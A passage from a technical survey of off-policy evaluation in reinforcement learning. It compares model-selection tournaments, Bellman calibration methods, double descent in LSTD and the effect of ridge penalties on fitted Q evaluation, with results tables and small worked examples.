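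*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes a simpler method, LSTD-Tournament. For each candidate, it multiplies the one-step errors on held-out records by the values of another candidate and takes the average. For the true function, this average is zero in expectation whichever candidate supplies the multiplier. The method scores each candidate by its average farthest from zero and picks the one whose score is closest to zero. Like LSTD, it needs only one next state per record. But the guarantee weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, because the LSTD matrix that uses them as features is then almost singular.

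Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, use the difference between two candidates as the multiplier. If one of the two is the true function, this difference Δ is the other's error, and the average equals E[Δ(Δ − γPπΔ)], where Pπ averages over the next step. With on-policy data, this is at least 1−γ times the mean squared error. For other data, the guarantee assumes that the absolute value of the same expression, for the difference between any candidate and the best one, is at least κ times the mean square of that difference. A penalty limits the influence of poor comparisons when no candidate is exactly right. The error of the chosen function is then at most

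error of the best candidate + (2/κ) × its Bellman error + a term of order √(log(m)/n)/κ,

for m candidates and n held-out records. More held-out data reduce only the last term. The constant κ can also be zero. In the two-state example with γ = 5/6, the average is zero for every multiple of the feature, so this test cannot distinguish the true values from the wrong ones.

Van der Laan and colleagues compared the methods on Hopper and on DeepOPE, a benchmark of policies for simulated robots. The table shows the average absolute error of the selected function's estimated return. The Hopper errors are in units of return, while the DeepOPE errors are fractions of the range between the best and worst reference policies, averaged over 220 settings with 60 neural FQE fits each.

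| Selection method | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.60 |
| Pairwise differences, estimated occupancy weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.60 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.59 |
| Squared TD loss | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.73 |

The TD loss did worst in every column, as the identity suggests. But even the best method's average error on DeepOPE was more than half the range between policies. The candidates may all have been poor, or the methods may have missed a good one. The occupancy weights gave an advantage in separate tests where about a tenth of the logged trajectories came from the policy under evaluation.

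### Bellman calibration

Another approach keeps the fitted function and corrects its predictions. A 2025 procedure by van der Laan and Kallus groups states by their predicted value, replaces each group's prediction with the group's average Bellman target, then repeats with the new predictions. A function is Bellman calibrated if its predictions match these averages, but it can still be inaccurate. For example, the constant 2.5 is Bellman calibrated for the engine with equal weights because its targets, 3.25 and 1.75, average 2.5.

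*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* groups states by their predicted error instead. It fits an error model to a small sample from the policy, then uses a much larger log to estimate one correction per group. In the engine example, the one-step targets average 0.75 above the prediction at low mileage and 0.75 below it at high mileage, so the error model separates the two states and the repeated corrections converge to the true values.

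The bound for this method again separates the error that more logged data can reduce from the error it cannot. With B groups and n logged records, the sample error is of order √(B/n), up to a logarithmic factor, so B plays the role of the number of features. The remaining part, called the refinement error, is the variation in prediction error within groups, which a single correction per group cannot remove. It can shrink if the sample from the policy grows and the error model improves. In the version used in the experiments, the bound also contains an inherent Bellman error, which need not shrink as either sample grows.

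In a simulation of customer promotions, a neural network's root mean squared error, scaled by 1−γ, was 0.83. Grouping by predicted value lowered it to 0.72, and grouping by predicted error lowered it to 0.61. On three simulated robots, grouping by predicted error reduced the error by 7% to 10%, while grouping by predicted value increased it slightly on two and by 15% on the third.

An improvement after calibration shows that the original predictions had a systematic error, but the features may not be the cause. In the promotion test, for example, the original network had learned the value of the logging policy instead of the policy under evaluation. Even if calibration brings no improvement, the predictions may still have large errors within the groups.

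### More features than samples

The sample error σ²d/n for fixed inputs stops being informative once d reaches n. The fit then reproduces every target, including its noise, so the error at the sampled inputs is σ² however many features there are. At new inputs, the error depends strongly on d. The earlier formula for Gaussian features, σ²d/(n−d−1), becomes very large as d approaches n. With more features than records, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest one. The part of the error due to noise is then σ²n/(d−n−1), which falls as d grows. For 1,000 records and σ = 1, the two formulas give:

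| Features | Squared error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

This second fall in the error is called double descent. The fit can still be poor when the error due to noise is small. With 10,000 equally spread Gaussian features, the shortest solution captures on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector. The rest is also sample error, since more records would remove it, but it does not appear in the table.

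*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (2023) finds the same pattern for LSTD. The analysis lets the number of features and the number of distinct visited states grow in a fixed ratio. The true Bellman error peaks when the two numbers are equal, so repeated visits to the same states do not move the peak. The peak disappears with a stronger ridge penalty, or when almost no states remain unvisited. The analysis does not cover off-policy data.

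Wang and colleagues ran a simulation near such a peak, with 100 features and either 100 or 200 records. The features expressed the true values exactly and the rewards had no noise. The current and next features were independent, so with unlimited data L would be zero and FQE would find the answer in one round. In the simulation, sample error alone made FQE's error grow exponentially, much faster with 100 records than with 200.

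A ridge penalty stabilizes ordinary regression by shrinking the weights that the data determine poorly, but it can do harm in off-policy evaluation. Suppose the rewards in the two-state example are −0.8 and 0.2, so that the true weight is 1 for γ = 0.9. Then A and b are both −0.2. A penalty λ changes the LSTD solution to b/(A+λ), and each round of FQE multiplies the weight's distance from that solution by 2.7/(2.5+λ).

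| Penalty λ | LSTD weight | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Diverges |
| 0.1 | 2 | Diverges |
| 0.2 | No solution | Diverges |
| 0.3 | −2 | Converges to −2 |
| 1 | −0.25 | Converges to −0.25 |

Every penalty strong enough to make FQE converge in this example gives the weight the wrong sign.
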